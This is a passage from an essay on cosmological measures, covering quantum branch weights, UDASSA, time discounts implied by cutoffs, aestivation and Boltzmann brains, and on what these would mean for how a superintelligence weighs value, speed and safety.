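The closest precedent for using one set of weights for both prediction and value comes from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum experiment happens, each in its own world, or branch. The quantum state of the universe is a sum with one term for each world. Each term is multiplied by a number α_i, and the squares |α_i|² add up to one. The physicist Lev Vaidman calls |α_i|² a world's measure of existence.

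Suppose standard quantum mechanics gives outcome A a probability of 1/3 and outcome B a probability of 2/3. If both outcomes happen, it is unclear what the probability of 1/3 refers to. Vaidman answers this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) by imagining that the experimenter takes a sleeping pill before the experiment, and that assistants carry the sleeper to room A or room B depending on the result. On waking, but before opening their eyes, the experimenter in each world can sensibly ask "Which room am I in?" and should give room A a probability of 1/3.

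Vaidman applies this weighting to concern as well as belief. His Behavior Principle holds that we care about the worlds that follow from ours in proportion to their measures of existence. It explains why nobody should play Russian roulette with a gun controlled by a quantum device, even for a fortune. The player will survive and be rich in some world, but the worlds in which the player is dead have a much larger combined measure.

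Counting worlds equally would make concern for an outcome depend on trivial events. Suppose world A has measure 1/3 and world B has measure 2/3, and the experimenter in B then performs another experiment, with two equally weighted outcomes that nobody cares about. There are now three worlds of measure 1/3, two of which have outcome B. This irrelevant experiment raises B's share from 1/2 to 2/3 by a simple count, but leaves it at 2/3 by measure.

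This is good support for weights of some kind, but it does not carry over easily to cosmology. Branch weights come from the quantum state, and many experiments have confirmed the probabilities they give, whereas cosmologists still have to choose between rival measures. The weights of the branches that follow from your world also add up to its weight now, so your welfare does not matter less tomorrow just because each branch has a lower weight. A cosmological measure does not guarantee this, and it may give one person a lower weight than another without any compensation elsewhere. Vaidman's principle is also about an agent's own successors, not distant strangers.

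Page argues that the usual quantum rule cannot even supply all the probabilities in a universe with copies. Suppose two identical observers, at places B and C, don't know which of them they are. If an observation has a 10 percent chance at B and a 30 percent chance at C, its overall chance should be somewhere between. Page proves that no fixed operator of the usual kind gives an intermediate answer for every quantum state. A physicist therefore also needs weights for the two places, which a cosmological measure has to provide.

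Even for quantum branches, the link between weight and concern is disputed. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to derive it from the theory of rational choice. If you are indifferent between receiving $20 in the branches where an electron's spin is up and $10 in every branch, you are giving the spin-up branches a weight of 1/2. Deutsch used symmetry arguments to conclude that a rational agent must adopt the quantum weights. The philosopher David Wallace later spelled out the assumptions, one of which is that an agent doesn't care how finely the branches divide. Critics first called the argument circular and then attacked the assumptions. Vaidman himself treats the connection between measure and probability as a postulate. If physicists still have to postulate it for their best-tested weights, they will surely have to postulate it for a cutoff too.

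### What a low weight leaves unchanged

Vaidman also observes that he cannot experience his own measure of existence. However tiny it is, he writes, "I feel the same weight and see the same brightness". This is the most direct point against value weighting. If an experience matters because of what it is like for the person who has it, its measure seems irrelevant.

Vaidman nevertheless accepts the Behavior Principle, and the two views are consistent if a weight works like a number of people. Your headache feels the same whether you are the only patient or one of a million, but a million headaches matter more than one. In an infinite universe, where ordinary counting fails, a measure could replace the number of people.

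That answer is convincing when a weight measures how common a kind of experience is, but much less convincing when two individuals have different weights. If two patients are in equal pain, there is only one of each, so a difference in numbers can't explain why one should count a thousand times as much as the other.

People who believe that everyone counts equally also face a mathematical problem. If everyone on an infinite list has the same weight, the weights add up to infinity if that weight is positive and to zero if it is zero, so they cannot add up to one. A global cutoff avoids the problem by giving each individual a zero share and assigning weights only to kinds. A rule that gives individuals positive weights must favour some of them to keep the sum finite. Its defenders can use this to defend unequal weights in general, but it would not justify any particular inequality, and the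 agent would still have to explain why the people it favours should come first.

A cutoff may also have no moral significance at all. Page's factor of 1/(1 + t²) keeps a sum over infinite time finite, but that is no reason to think suffering matters less when the universe is older. Similarly, light-cone time and the causal patch are dual methods that weight late events differently but lead to the same predictions, so we cannot use those predictions to decide whether a particular late event should count in full.

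A defender could reply that the two rules agree on how common each kind of event is, and that value weighting needs nothing more. A defender could also say that the weights describe what exists, as Page's degrees of existence would, or that it makes no sense to talk about events outside one causal patch. These replies may be right, but they depend on a particular view of reality, so an agent that trusts a measure only because it predicts well cannot use them.

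### Weighting people by simplicity

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", bases weights on how easy an experience is to describe rather than on the geometry of spacetime. It assigns these weights to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience. Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it.

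One first chooses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and then finds the shortest program that makes it output a given observer-moment. In the usual picture, one part of the program generates a universe from its laws and starting conditions, and the other part finds the observer-moment inside it. If the whole program is L bits long, the observer-moment has a weight roughly proportional to 2^(−L).

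Suppose Ana and Ben live in the same universe, which takes 500 bits to generate. Locating Ana's present moment takes another 40 bits, and locating Ben's takes 50. The programs are 540 and 550 bits long, so Ana's moment has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of Ben's. The 500 bits they share don't affect this ratio. An agent that used these weights for value would rather spare Ana a minute of pain than spare a thousand people in Ben's position the same pain.

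UDASSA has the advantage that it can give finite weights to infinitely many observers. It also offers an answer to Bostrom's puzzle about dividing a computer that runs a conscious mind. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, considered a computer two atoms thick that is split into two computers, each one atom thick. Before the split, two equally short descriptions point to the mind, one for each layer. Afterwards, one description points to each of the two minds. The total weight stays the same, so the split has no moral importance. But this also means that a mind on the thicker computer counts twice as much as a mind on a thinner one. It should therefore be willing to give something up to avoid having its wires thinned, although it could never notice the difference.

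The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined UDASSA at length and thinks its results are very hard to accept. His example in *On infinite ethics* is an endless row of rooms with one person in each, numbered in binary from 0. He first gives rooms 0 and 1 a weight of 1/4 each and halves the weight with every extra digit. These weights do not have a finite sum, because the number of rooms doubles with every digit, so each additional length contributes another 1/4. Dividing by three solves the problem and leaves his objections intact:

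| Digits in the room number | Number of rooms | Weight of each room | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/36 | 1/9 |
| 4 or more | Infinitely many | 1/108 or less | 2/9 |

The first four rooms have a combined weight of 2/3. If the people in them are happy, at +1, and everyone else is miserable, at −1, then V = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so four happy people outweigh infinitely many miserable ones. The rule also has strange results when only four people exist. Moving them from rooms 100–103 to rooms 0–3 makes their happiness count 486 times as much, although none of them feels any better. An agent following the rule would give up a great deal to move them.

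The weights also do not guarantee a finite total. If happiness triples with every extra digit, each room contributes the same amount and the sum is infinite. It is still infinite if everyone becomes a million times happier, so the total does not reflect the improvement. Christiano suggests that a single moment of experience can hold only so much pleasure, or that more intense moments take more bits to describe. Carlsmith thinks this avoids the problem without solving it. The first suggestion is plausible for human brains, but a superintelligence might be able to build minds with far more intense experiences.

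Carlsmith also doubts that these weights are good guides to belief. Suppose you fall asleep and wake up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Each time, someone offers you a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. The number 2 has one more binary digit than the number 1, so on his simplified version of UDASSA you are three times as likely to be in room 1. The bet then seems to be worth 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5. But if you accept it both times, you lose $40. Anyone who supports value weighting because they think belief and choice should use the same weights should worry about this result.

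The actual shortest program probably would not use room numbers, and nobody knows what it would use. It might search for atoms, computers, or people standing next to large signs. Choosing a different Turing machine can also change the lengths of the programs, and a ten-bit change would be enough to erase Ana's advantage over Ben. Carlsmith says he can only guess at what UDASSA implies, even in simple cases. A superintelligence might make better guesses, but it would also have an incentive to influence the answer. If large signs made nearby people easier to locate, a superintelligence could raise those people's weight by building larger signs, and rival civilisations might use whole galaxies to build monuments.

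One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended the weights with an example in which you flip a coin until it comes up tails. You must choose between suffering if this takes more than 100 flips and suffering if it takes fewer than 100. The first option is obviously better, although it leads to suffering in infinitely many outcomes and the second in only 99. Simply counting outcomes is therefore a mistake, and the reader thinks simply counting people may be one too. But only one of the coin's outcomes will happen, whereas all the people in Carlsmith's rooms exist. Some supporters of simplicity weights accept that these people are equally real and say the weights only describe how much an agent cares about each of them. That removes the mystery about existence, but caring less about someone because of the number on their door looks like prejudice.

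### If everyone exists somewhere

More appealing conclusions can follow when the weights describe how common each kind of life is. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the developers of functional decision theory, discusses a "Big World", which is so large compared with the range of possible people that every plausible baby is born somewhere. If you decide not to create a child, that child is still born in other regions. Yudkowsky concludes that we should worry less about creating many people and more about how well people live.

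In Yudkowsky's example, one baby is born into an unhappy region for every 999 born into happy ones. If the happy regions had ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, the share of people who are at least somewhat happy would rise from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Yudkowsky thinks this change would make things worse, at least if the unhappy lives are not too terrible.

If a very happy life is worth 1 and an unhappy one −1, the total is 998 under either policy, but the average falls from 0.998 to about 0.1 when the population is 9,991 instead of 1,000. A superintelligence that ranked universes by their totals would be indifferent between the policies, while one that used value weighting would strongly prefer the smaller population. Given a galaxy, the second would support fewer people in much greater comfort. Yudkowsky also thinks people already alive in our region have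 a stronger claim on us than those not yet born here.

He does not present this as a finished theory, and admits that he is confused about how to reason about copies. Readers asked how anyone could improve the universe if every possible life occurs anyway. One reply was that an agent can change how much of a person exists, or how much of that person's future is good. The view therefore needs something like a measure, which Yudkowsky calls "reality-fluid" as a reminder of how little he understands it.

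Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligence might not put its neighbours first. Suppose it wants each possible person to be happy in as large a share of their copies as possible, and it can run 1,000 happy copies of one mind. If that mind has only 1,000 other copies in a given volume, all unhappy, the happy share rises from zero to one half. If it has a billion unhappy copies, the share rises to only about one in a million. The superintelligence would therefore do better to search for rare and exotic minds. It would almost entirely neglect the people around it, who are probably common, since otherwise we would not expect to find them here. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes nobody ever expects to die. However, the problem arises only if the agent takes a separate average for each person. In the single sum V, a common mind has more weight than a rare one.

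### The price of an average

The sum V protects an agent from presence-or-absence fanaticism. Adding a new kind of experience changes V little if that kind has a tiny weight. A policy of curing patients is worthwhile even if infinitely many others stay ill, provided that it reduces the share of experiences that are painful. V also limits the value of long shots if every u(i) lies between −B and B. No change to the universe can then be worth more than 2B, so a one in 10^100 chance of an endless supply of blissful lives is worth at most 2B/10^100.

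In return, the agent has to accept the consequences of using an average. Suppose new experiences of value u take up a share δ of the total weight. The old experiences keep the remaining share, 1 − δ, so V becomes (1 − δ)V + δu. The change is

δ(u − V).

New lives therefore improve the universe whenever they are better than the existing average, even if they are terrible. If the average is −10, adding lives at −5 that make up a tenth of the resulting total weight raises V to −9.5. A superintelligence that believed the universe was mostly torment would have a reason to fill its galaxy with milder torment. If the average were +10, it would have a reason to prevent happy lives worth +5. It would have to estimate how well life goes across the whole universe before deciding whether a happy child should be born.

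This problem comes from dividing by the number of experiences, and using a measure doesn't require that division. Carlsmith's rooms keep their weights even when empty, so adding a miserable person always makes things worse. Under a global cutoff, an agent could add up the good and bad experiences per pocket universe, as in the earlier example where copies of a superintelligence each save a billion lives. Miserable lives would then always count against a plan. But the number of experiences per pocket universe has no obvious upper limit, so a small chance that the universe is enormously more crowded than it seems could again dominate every decision.

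Christiano has suggested a position between the total and the average. He thinks that twice as much flourishing within a given universe is close to twice as valuable, but that size makes little difference when comparing universes. If one universe has a size of 10^20 and an equally simple one has a size of 10^30, he might care twice as much about the larger one, or hardly any more, but certainly not 10^10 times as much. An individual life in the larger universe would then count for at most about two ten-billionths as much as one in the smaller. An agent with this view would not create misery to improve an average or let the largest conceivable universe determine all its choices. But it would have to accept that a person's suffering matters less because of how many other people exist in places that person will never see.

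## The time discount hidden in each measure

Under a cutoff, a person's weight also depends on when they live. An agent that weights value by one of the leading measures therefore has to discount the future at a rate set by the expansion of space.

### Why later events lose weight

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, imagine people who are each born with a watch that reads 1 o'clock and who die just after it reads 2 o'clock. Under a global cutoff, the number of events of any kind that have happened by time t eventually grows as

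N(t) ≈ C exp(γt).

The constant C differs from one kind of event to another, but γ is the same for all of them. Suppose that the hour between the two readings takes up an interval Δt on the clock that defines the cutoff. Everyone who has seen 2 o'clock by time t had seen 1 o'clock by time t − Δt, so

N(2 o'clock) / N(1 o'clock) = exp(−γΔt).

Moving the cutoff later multiplies both counts by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The measure therefore gives the second reading less weight than the first, even though nothing in the story prevents anyone from seeing both.

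In scale-factor time, γ is very close to 3, because volumes grow as exp(3t) and the number of pocket universes grows almost as fast. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008) show in *Properties of the scale factor measure* that γ is less than 3 only by the decay rate of the longest-lived vacuum, which is tiny. An event's weight is thus inversely proportional to the volume a given piece of space has reached by then. A 26 percent increase in lengths doubles the volume and so halves the weight.

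The fat geodesic measure gives a more intuitive picture of the same discount. Later events get less weight because expanding space carries galaxies out of the fixed-width tube, leaving fewer of those events inside.

In our universe, the weight halves in 3.3 billion years under both the fat geodesic and the scale-factor cutoff. For the causal patch, Bousso and colleagues took all the observers who are now inside the cosmic horizon and calculated when expansion will carry each one out. Half will have left after 3.7 billion years. Light-cone time gives the same answer because it is dual to the causal patch. The average time before an observer reaches the cutoff is 5 billion years for the fat geodesic and the scale-factor cutoff, and 5.3 billion for the causal patch and light-cone time. These times correspond to a discount of about 0.00000002 percent a year, which is extremely small by the standards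 of economics.

The proper-time cutoff is the exception, because delaying an event by roughly one Planck time removes most of its weight. This is the youngness problem applied to successive moments of a single life.

### Whether time really ends

Some people reach the cutoff between 1 and 2 o'clock. Bousso and colleagues conclude that time ends for them, and that it will probably end for our own galaxy within about 5 billion years.

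An obvious objection is that the cutoff is only a calculating device, and that these people live on beyond it. Bousso and colleagues answer by comparing two finite civilisations that grow exponentially and whose members all have the same watches. In one, births stop on a certain date and everyone already alive lives to see 2 o'clock. In the other, a comet kills everyone on that date. A historian with records only up to some earlier date could not tell the two apart, since both sets of records would include people who had seen 1 o'clock but not yet 2. These unfinished lives are an artefact of incomplete records in the first civilisation, but in the second some lives really are cut short, and the records give the right proportion of them.

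The historian would have to look at a civilisation's whole population to find out whether the records came from it. In eternal inflation, the whole population is infinite and has no definite proportions. Bousso and colleagues therefore argue that the cutoff defines the population rather than just sampling it, so the interrupted lives are as real as any others.

Their other argument uses a puzzle that Guth and Vanchurin had raised in conversation. Someone tosses a fair coin before you fall asleep and sets your alarm for a short nap or a long one, depending on the result. When you wake, you don't know how long you have slept. Half of the people who fall asleep have short naps. But if the universe grows a thousandfold between the two alarms, then among those who wake before the cutoff, short sleepers outnumber long sleepers by a thousand to one. The odds that your nap was short have changed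 from even to 1,000 to 1, though you seem to have learned nothing. If time can end, the puzzle disappears. When you wake, you learn that time has not ended yet, which was much more likely if your nap was short.

Under light-cone time and the causal patch, nobody would ever see time end for someone else, because anyone in a position to see it would have reached the cutoff first. But we can observe that time has not ended so far, which counts heavily against the proper-time cutoff, because that cutoff makes an end within the next second overwhelmingly likely.

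The physical meaning of such an end is unclear. For the causal patch, Bousso and colleagues suggest that observers at the edge might undergo something similar to an object falling into a black hole, which, seen from outside, seems to heat up and dissolve at the horizon. Freivogel, a co-author, later wrote that predicting an end of time without an obvious physical mechanism "seems wrong", but that avoiding the prediction might require a radical change in how physicists think about measures. He thinks it is a matter of judgment whether this makes all such cutoffs unsatisfactory.

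### A reading on which time goes on

Guth and Vanchurin accept the same weights but deny that time has to end. They argue that a starting state and the laws of physics define the infinite multiverse before anyone chooses a measure, much as the rule "add one" defines the whole numbers. They treat the cutoff as only a step in taking a limit. Similarly, half of the whole numbers up to N have doubles larger than N, however large N becomes, but every whole number can still be doubled.

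Guth and Vanchurin explain the sleeper's odds by imagining two subjects in each experiment, one of whom takes a short nap and the other a long one. Both always wake up and send a report to a public archive, so every experiment produces one report of each kind. But the number of experiments keeps growing, so the short-nap reports that arrive at any moment come from a later and larger set of experiments than the long-nap reports. If the multiverse grows by a factor Z between the two alarms, short-nap reports always arrive Z times as often. Guth and Vanchurin call this time-delay bias. When the delay before a report depends on the result, an observer who goes by the measure should expect to see more of the results with the shorter delay. In a finite population, the number of long-nap reports would eventually equal the number of short-nap reports, but in one that grows forever it never does.

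They test the idea with bets that pay out at different times depending on the result. Such a bet breaks even under the measure if the interest rate equals the growth rate of the multiverse. A bank serving the whole multiverse could offer this rate forever, because each day's new deposits would cover that day's withdrawals. On Earth this would be a Ponzi scheme. On this reading, the discount comes from the growing number of newcomers, and it does not mean that a particular person loses anything by waiting.

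Guth and Vanchurin also ask whether you could use the bias to choose which kind of universe you live in. Suppose the mass of the Higgs particle has one of two values with equal probability, and you prefer the first. You sleep through the measurement, and a friend wakes you after a minute if it shows the value you want and after an hour if it doesn't. When you wake, the measure gives odds of Z to 1 that the mass has the value you want. But two hours after the measurement, the odds are even again. You have only arranged to sleep through the first hour in the universe you like less. The trick seems powerful only because, when Z is large, the measure gives that hour more weight than the rest of your life.

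Guth and Vanchurin do not think people have to value their lives that way. The late stages of a life contribute little to averages over the multiverse, but, they write, "I can still value them as much as I choose."

They grant that the rival reading, in which time really ends, has one advantage. It makes the universe finite, so simple counting explains why the cutoff gives the right probabilities. On their own reading, the measure is a prescription with no known mechanism behind it.

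### What each reading implies for value

If time really ends, the discount reflects an ordinary risk. Someone who rejects value weighting still has to multiply the value of a future year by the chance that it will come, and no precaution can raise that chance. An end of time would also remove the problem of infinite value, because a universe that stops at a cutoff contains finitely many lives, whose value an agent can add up.

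If time does not end, the whole future happens, and only value weighting can justify caring less about it. That justification is weaker here than in other cases, because a low weight is easiest to accept when it means that a kind of experience is rare. The early and late years of a civilisation belong to the same history, and every civilisation that survives has both. Suppose that a superintelligence and all its copies can each provide either one good year now or two equally good years in 5 billion years. Every copy's history contains more good if they all wait. But the later years have only about 36 percent of the weight, so together they count for 0.72 of a year, and value weighting favours acting now. That choice is hard to defend as impartial, because it leaves every history with less good.

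The discount therefore has a firm basis if time ends and a doubtful one if it doesn't, but an agent that accepts it for either reason will make the same calculations.

### Speed against safety

The calculations from here on are this report's own, except where a source is cited. Like the half-lives above, they assume at first that space expands evenly everywhere.

Consider a civilisation that produces the same value every year for 10^14 years, roughly until the last stars burn out. Without a discount it is worth 10^14 years of value. With one, its worth is the sum of the yearly weights,

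V = ∫ w(τ) dτ ≈ 5 × 10^9 weighted years,

where w(τ) is the weight of a year that lies τ years ahead, relative to a year now. This equals the average time before an observer reaches the cutoff, because w(τ) is also the share of observers who have not yet reached it. Almost all of the value comes in the first 20 billion years. Making the civilisation last ten times as long would add practically nothing.

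Now suppose that a superintelligence can begin this future at once or take extra time to make it safer. If it waits for D years, it loses the first D years of value, but its precautions reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. When survival is already very likely, the gain is 0.01 × V and the loss is about D. The longest delay worth accepting is therefore

D ≈ 0.01 × 5 × 10^9 = 50 million years.

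Without the discount, the same precaution would justify a delay of 10^12 years, 20,000 times as long. A lower chance of survival justifies a longer wait, because there is less to lose by waiting. With the discount, if the chance were 50 percent, raising it to 51 percent would justify a delay of about 100 million years.

Given these numbers, the discount seems to make little difference to decisions on a human timescale. A delay of ten years loses about two billionths of the total value, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than two in a billion. Without the discount, the threshold is one in ten trillion. With either figure, an agent would accept a delay of decades for any noticeable improvement in safety.

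The discount has more effect on plans that take billions of years. If a civilisation needs 10 billion years to settle the galaxies it will eventually occupy, each year at full size has about a seventh of the weight of a year today. Settling them in 5 billion years would raise this to over a third, so faster spacecraft would be a much higher priority than a longer final era. Even an agent that doesn't discount the future has some reason to hurry, because the universe is expanding and a civilisation that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies.

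The proper-time cutoff gives an event at least exp(10^43) times more weight if it happens one second sooner. The whole future is worth about as much as the next Planck time, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify waiting only a hundredth of a Planck time. Planning would be pointless for a superintelligence that followed this measure, since even comparing two options would take too long. It would do whatever produced some value first.

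### Waiting for a colder universe

The discount has its largest effect on the plan of delaying computation until the universe is colder, which would otherwise look very attractive. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that advanced civilisations may be sleeping until then. Erasing one bit at temperature T uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and even the best computer has to erase some bits to correct its errors. As space expands, the background radiation cools, so each unit of stored energy can power more computation.

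The cooling stops after about 1.4 × 10^12 years, when the background radiation becomes colder than the faint warmth of empty space. By then, a given amount of energy could run about 10^30 times as much computation as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy, would then support more computation than the whole observable universe could today. They call this long dormancy aestivation, the word for the dormancy of some animals in hot summers.

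They also explain why impatience need not stop a civilisation from waiting. A civilisation that runs on computers could pause itself and experience the wait as an instant. But a measure's discount depends on how much space expands during the wait, however short the wait feels.

With that discount, waiting fails at every stage. The temperature of the background is inversely proportional to the growth in lengths, so if lengths grow by a factor a, each unit of energy pays for a times as much computation. The weight of that computation falls by a factor of a³. Overall, the value of the stored energy changes by

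a × a^-3 = a^-2,

which gets smaller the longer the civilisation waits. Once dark energy dominates, lengths will grow by a factor of 2.7 about every 17.3 billion years. A wait of 10^12 years therefore multiplies the weight by

exp(−3 × 10^12 / (1.73 × 10^10)) ≈ 10^-75.

Even if the civilisation already had the full gain of 10^30 by then, it would keep only 10^-45 of the value it could have had at the start. A slightly different expansion rate would change the exponent by a few units but not the conclusion.

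A shorter sleep would not help either. Sandberg and colleagues mention a more practical stopping point after about 270 billion years, when heat is no longer the main cause of errors in stored data. Each unit of energy would then support roughly 3 × 10^8 times as much computation, but the weight would have dropped to about 10^-20.

The choice between the two readings matters especially for a civilisation that aestivates, which is like the sleeper with the long alarm. If time can end, almost no civilisation that goes to sleep for a trillion years ever wakes up. If Guth and Vanchurin are right, all of them may wake up to an enormous reward, but the measure gives that reward almost no weight.

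Even without a discount, the gain from waiting is disputed. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that Sandberg and colleagues wrongly assume that a computer must release its waste heat into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium, and a civilisation can move disorder into that matter at a fixed rate of exchange, whatever the background temperature. Waiting would help only once the civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, it would do better to compute and gather more matter. So even an agent that gives the far future full weight would have good reason to start early.

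### A galaxy group that holds together

The calculations so far assume that matter always thins out as space expands, but gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together. Sandberg and colleagues expect this group to be entirely cut off from other galaxies in about 100 billion years. A civilisation that stayed inside the group would not thin out, and the effect on the discount depends on the measure.

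The scale-factor clock nearly stops inside galaxies. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang found that if physicists use this local clock without smoothing it over larger regions, an event in a galaxy counts as if it had happened when the first clumps of dark matter formed, however late it really happens. The discount then disappears inside our group, and all 10^14 years count in full. The fat geodesic has much the same effect if physicists apply it literally inside a galaxy, because gravitationally bound matter does not drift out of the tube.

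Some evidence counts against this version, however. The scale-factor cutoff predicts roughly the right cosmological constant only if a larger constant dilutes observers. With the local clock, dilution no longer matters, and the predicted value can be up to 5,000 times the observed one. Stricter assumptions about what observers need would narrow the gap. But the local clock also favours universes with stronger initial variations in density. A universe with variations three times as strong and a cosmological constant 27 times as large would be 729 times as likely as ours.

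The causal patch depends on the discount in a similar way. If as many observers lived long after dark energy took over as lived around that time, the measure would have to exclude most of the later ones. Otherwise we would be atypical and its prediction would fail. An agent that trusts these measures because they predict the cosmological constant can't easily drop the discount.

Smoothing the scale-factor clock over large regions restores both the prediction and the discount, but Bousso and colleagues point out that the average expansion is only roughly defined even in our own surroundings. *New Scale Factor Measure* (Bousso 2012) proposes a rule that needs no smoothing. The clock runs backwards wherever matter is collapsing, and the measure follows each path only until it meets its neighbours. Bousso expects the rule to be hard to apply to realistic galaxies and leaves its predictions for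 later work. *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains* (2021) notes that the scale-factor cutoff still needs a special provision for regions where structures form.

Under the causal patch measure, the weight of our future would, by a rough estimate, fall as before for about 130 billion years and then level off near 10^-10 for as long as our galaxy group held together and our vacuum did not decay. A patch is centred on the path that defines it, so it always includes our group if that path stays in the group. But the measure averages over every patch that contains us now, and most of those follow paths in distant galaxies. Our group holds very roughly 10^-10 of the matter inside the cosmic horizon, so only about that share of the patches would continue to contain us. Light-cone time should behave the same way, because the light from a late event in the group would still reach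 everything that remained there.

The later period hardly affects the comparison between speed and safety. Over 10^14 years, a weight of 10^-10 adds only about 10,000 weighted years to the original 5 billion. The later period would matter more than the earlier one only if the civilisation lasted longer than about 5 × 10^19 years. By then, according to Sandberg and colleagues, encounters between stars would have broken up the galaxies unless someone prevented it.

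Under the causal patch, if a trillion-year sleep really multiplied the available computation by 10^30, a weight of 10^-10 would still leave a net gain of 10^20. The shorter sleep of 270 billion years would not be worthwhile, because its gain of 3 × 10^8 is too small to offset the loss of weight. An agent that used the causal patch would therefore need to know whether Bennett and colleagues are right about the physics, while one that used a smoothed scale-factor clock could ignore the question.

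The stationary and pocket-based measures have no comparable discount, because they do not give an event less weight for coming later in a pocket universe's history. The table shows what a superintelligence in our galaxy group would prioritise under each measure if it accepted value weighting.

| Measure | Speed | Safety | Longevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper time | Comes before everything else | Not worth even a moment's delay | No value beyond the present instant |
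| Scale factor, smoothed clock | Matters for plans that take billions of years | One point of risk is worth a delay of 50 million years | Very little value after 20 billion years |
| Causal patch and light-cone time | Matters for plans that take billions of years | One point of risk is worth a delay of 50 million years | A small, lasting value, which could justify a very long wait for a large enough gain |
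| Scale factor, local clock, and fat geodesic inside a galaxy | Matters mainly for reaching other galaxies in time | One point of risk is worth a delay of 10^12 years | Every year counts in full |
| Stationary and pocket-based | Matters mainly for reaching other galaxies in time | One point of risk is worth a delay of 10^12 years | Every year counts in full |

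## Boltzmann brains and what they would do to priorities

Under most of the leading measures, a civilisation's distant future loses weight because the expansion of space thins out its galaxies. But Boltzmann brains form at a steady rate in each unit of empty space, so their number grows with the volume, which cancels the loss of weight. A measure can therefore give almost no weight to a civilisation living a trillion years from now and nearly all its weight to brains that form long afterwards.

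### Why empty space has a temperature

When the vacuum has positive energy, space expands faster and faster. Beyond about 10^10 light-years in our universe, it carries objects away too quickly for their light ever to reach us. This boundary is a horizon, much like the one around a black hole. In the 1970s Hawking showed that quantum effects make a black hole's horizon give off heat, and he and Gary Gibbons then found a similar effect for the cosmic horizon. A particle detector in otherwise empty space would register a temperature of

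T = H / 2π,

where H is the expansion rate, in units that set the speed of light and the other relevant constants to 1. De Simone and colleagues put this temperature at 2.3 × 10^-30 K for our vacuum.

On the usual view, anything with a temperature fluctuates. Empty space would mostly contain particles of light and gravity with very little energy. Very rarely, enough energetic ones would collide in the same place to produce matter, and the matter would happen to assemble into a structure. For an object of mass M, the rate is about

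Γ ≈ H exp(−M/T).

Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, or about a gram of matter. M/T is then about 10^66, so the rate is about e^(−10^66). The exponent is almost the same whether the rate is per second or per billion years.

Because the mass is in the exponent, doubling it makes an object rarer by another factor of e^(10^66). So nearly all the observers that form this way would be the smallest structures capable of experience, alone in empty space, with memories of a past that never happened. Carroll points out that brains would not form more easily by evolution here, because empty space would first have to fluctuate into something like a whole biosphere.

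Freivogel works out how long it would take for an exact replica of the Earth to form by chance, and gets about 10^10 × e^(10^92) years. The recurrence time, after which everything inside the horizon returns close to an earlier state, is much longer still, at about 10^10 × e^(10^123) years. If our vacuum lasted that long, the number of these Boltzmann Earths in one causal patch would be

e^(10^123) / e^(10^92) ≈ e^(10^123),

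since subtracting 10^92 from 10^123 makes almost no difference. The same patch contains only about 10^22 ordinary Earths.

Whether Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers depends mostly on how long the vacuum lasts. Carroll compares two universes the size of the one we can observe. The first lasts about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our universe, and its expected number of Boltzmann brains is 10^96 × e^(−10^66), which is effectively zero. The second lasts for the recurrence time and contains about e^(10^122) of them. Both contain the same number of ordinary observers, somewhere between 10^11 and 10^124, depending on how common life is and whether civilisations simulate minds.

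### How fast a vacuum has to decay

Under the leading measures, a simple calculation shows when brains take over. Consider a region about the size of the horizon. It produces some number n of ordinary observers early on, while its stars are shining. Brains then form at a steady rate Γ_BB until the vacuum decays, which takes 1/Γ_decay on average. The expected number of brains is therefore Γ_BB/Γ_decay, and

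brains / ordinary observers ≈ (1/n) × Γ_BB / Γ_decay.

The value of n is practically irrelevant. The two rates are so small that De Simone and colleagues treat any factor below exp(10^14) as "roughly of order one", and even 10^100 observers fall far short of that. Ordinary observers outnumber brains if

Γ_decay > Γ_BB.

De Simone and colleagues derive the same ratio for the scale-factor cutoff. Every vacuum that can host Boltzmann brains has to meet this condition. Even if string theory has 10^500 vacua, a single vacuum that fails it could produce more Boltzmann brains than there are ordinary observers in all the others.

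The test is stricter for the longest-lived vacuum, because that vacuum fills almost all of the volume. Ordinary observers appear only after a rare jump from it to a vacuum of higher energy, which happens about once per recurrence time. Any vacuum that can host brains would surely make them more often than that. The scale-factor cutoff therefore passes the test only if the longest-lived vacuum cannot host brains. De Simone and colleagues find this plausible, because a vacuum that lasts so long probably has very little energy and no complex structures.

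It is harder to say whether the other vacua decay fast enough. Research cited by De Simone and colleagues suggests that one large class of string vacua decays at a rate of at least exp(−10^22). How fast brains form depends on what counts as a brain, and the table uses the most favourable vacuum for each kind of brain.

| What forms by chance | Estimated rate | Does a decay rate of exp(−10^22) prevent domination? |
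|---|---|---|
| A solar system in which observers evolve | exp(−10^85) | Yes |
| A brain like ours that can function | exp(−10^51) | Yes |
| A computer made of a thin gas, with a brain's information | At most exp(−10^21) | Not certainly |
| A computer that stores as much information as physics allows | At most exp(−10^16) | Not certainly |

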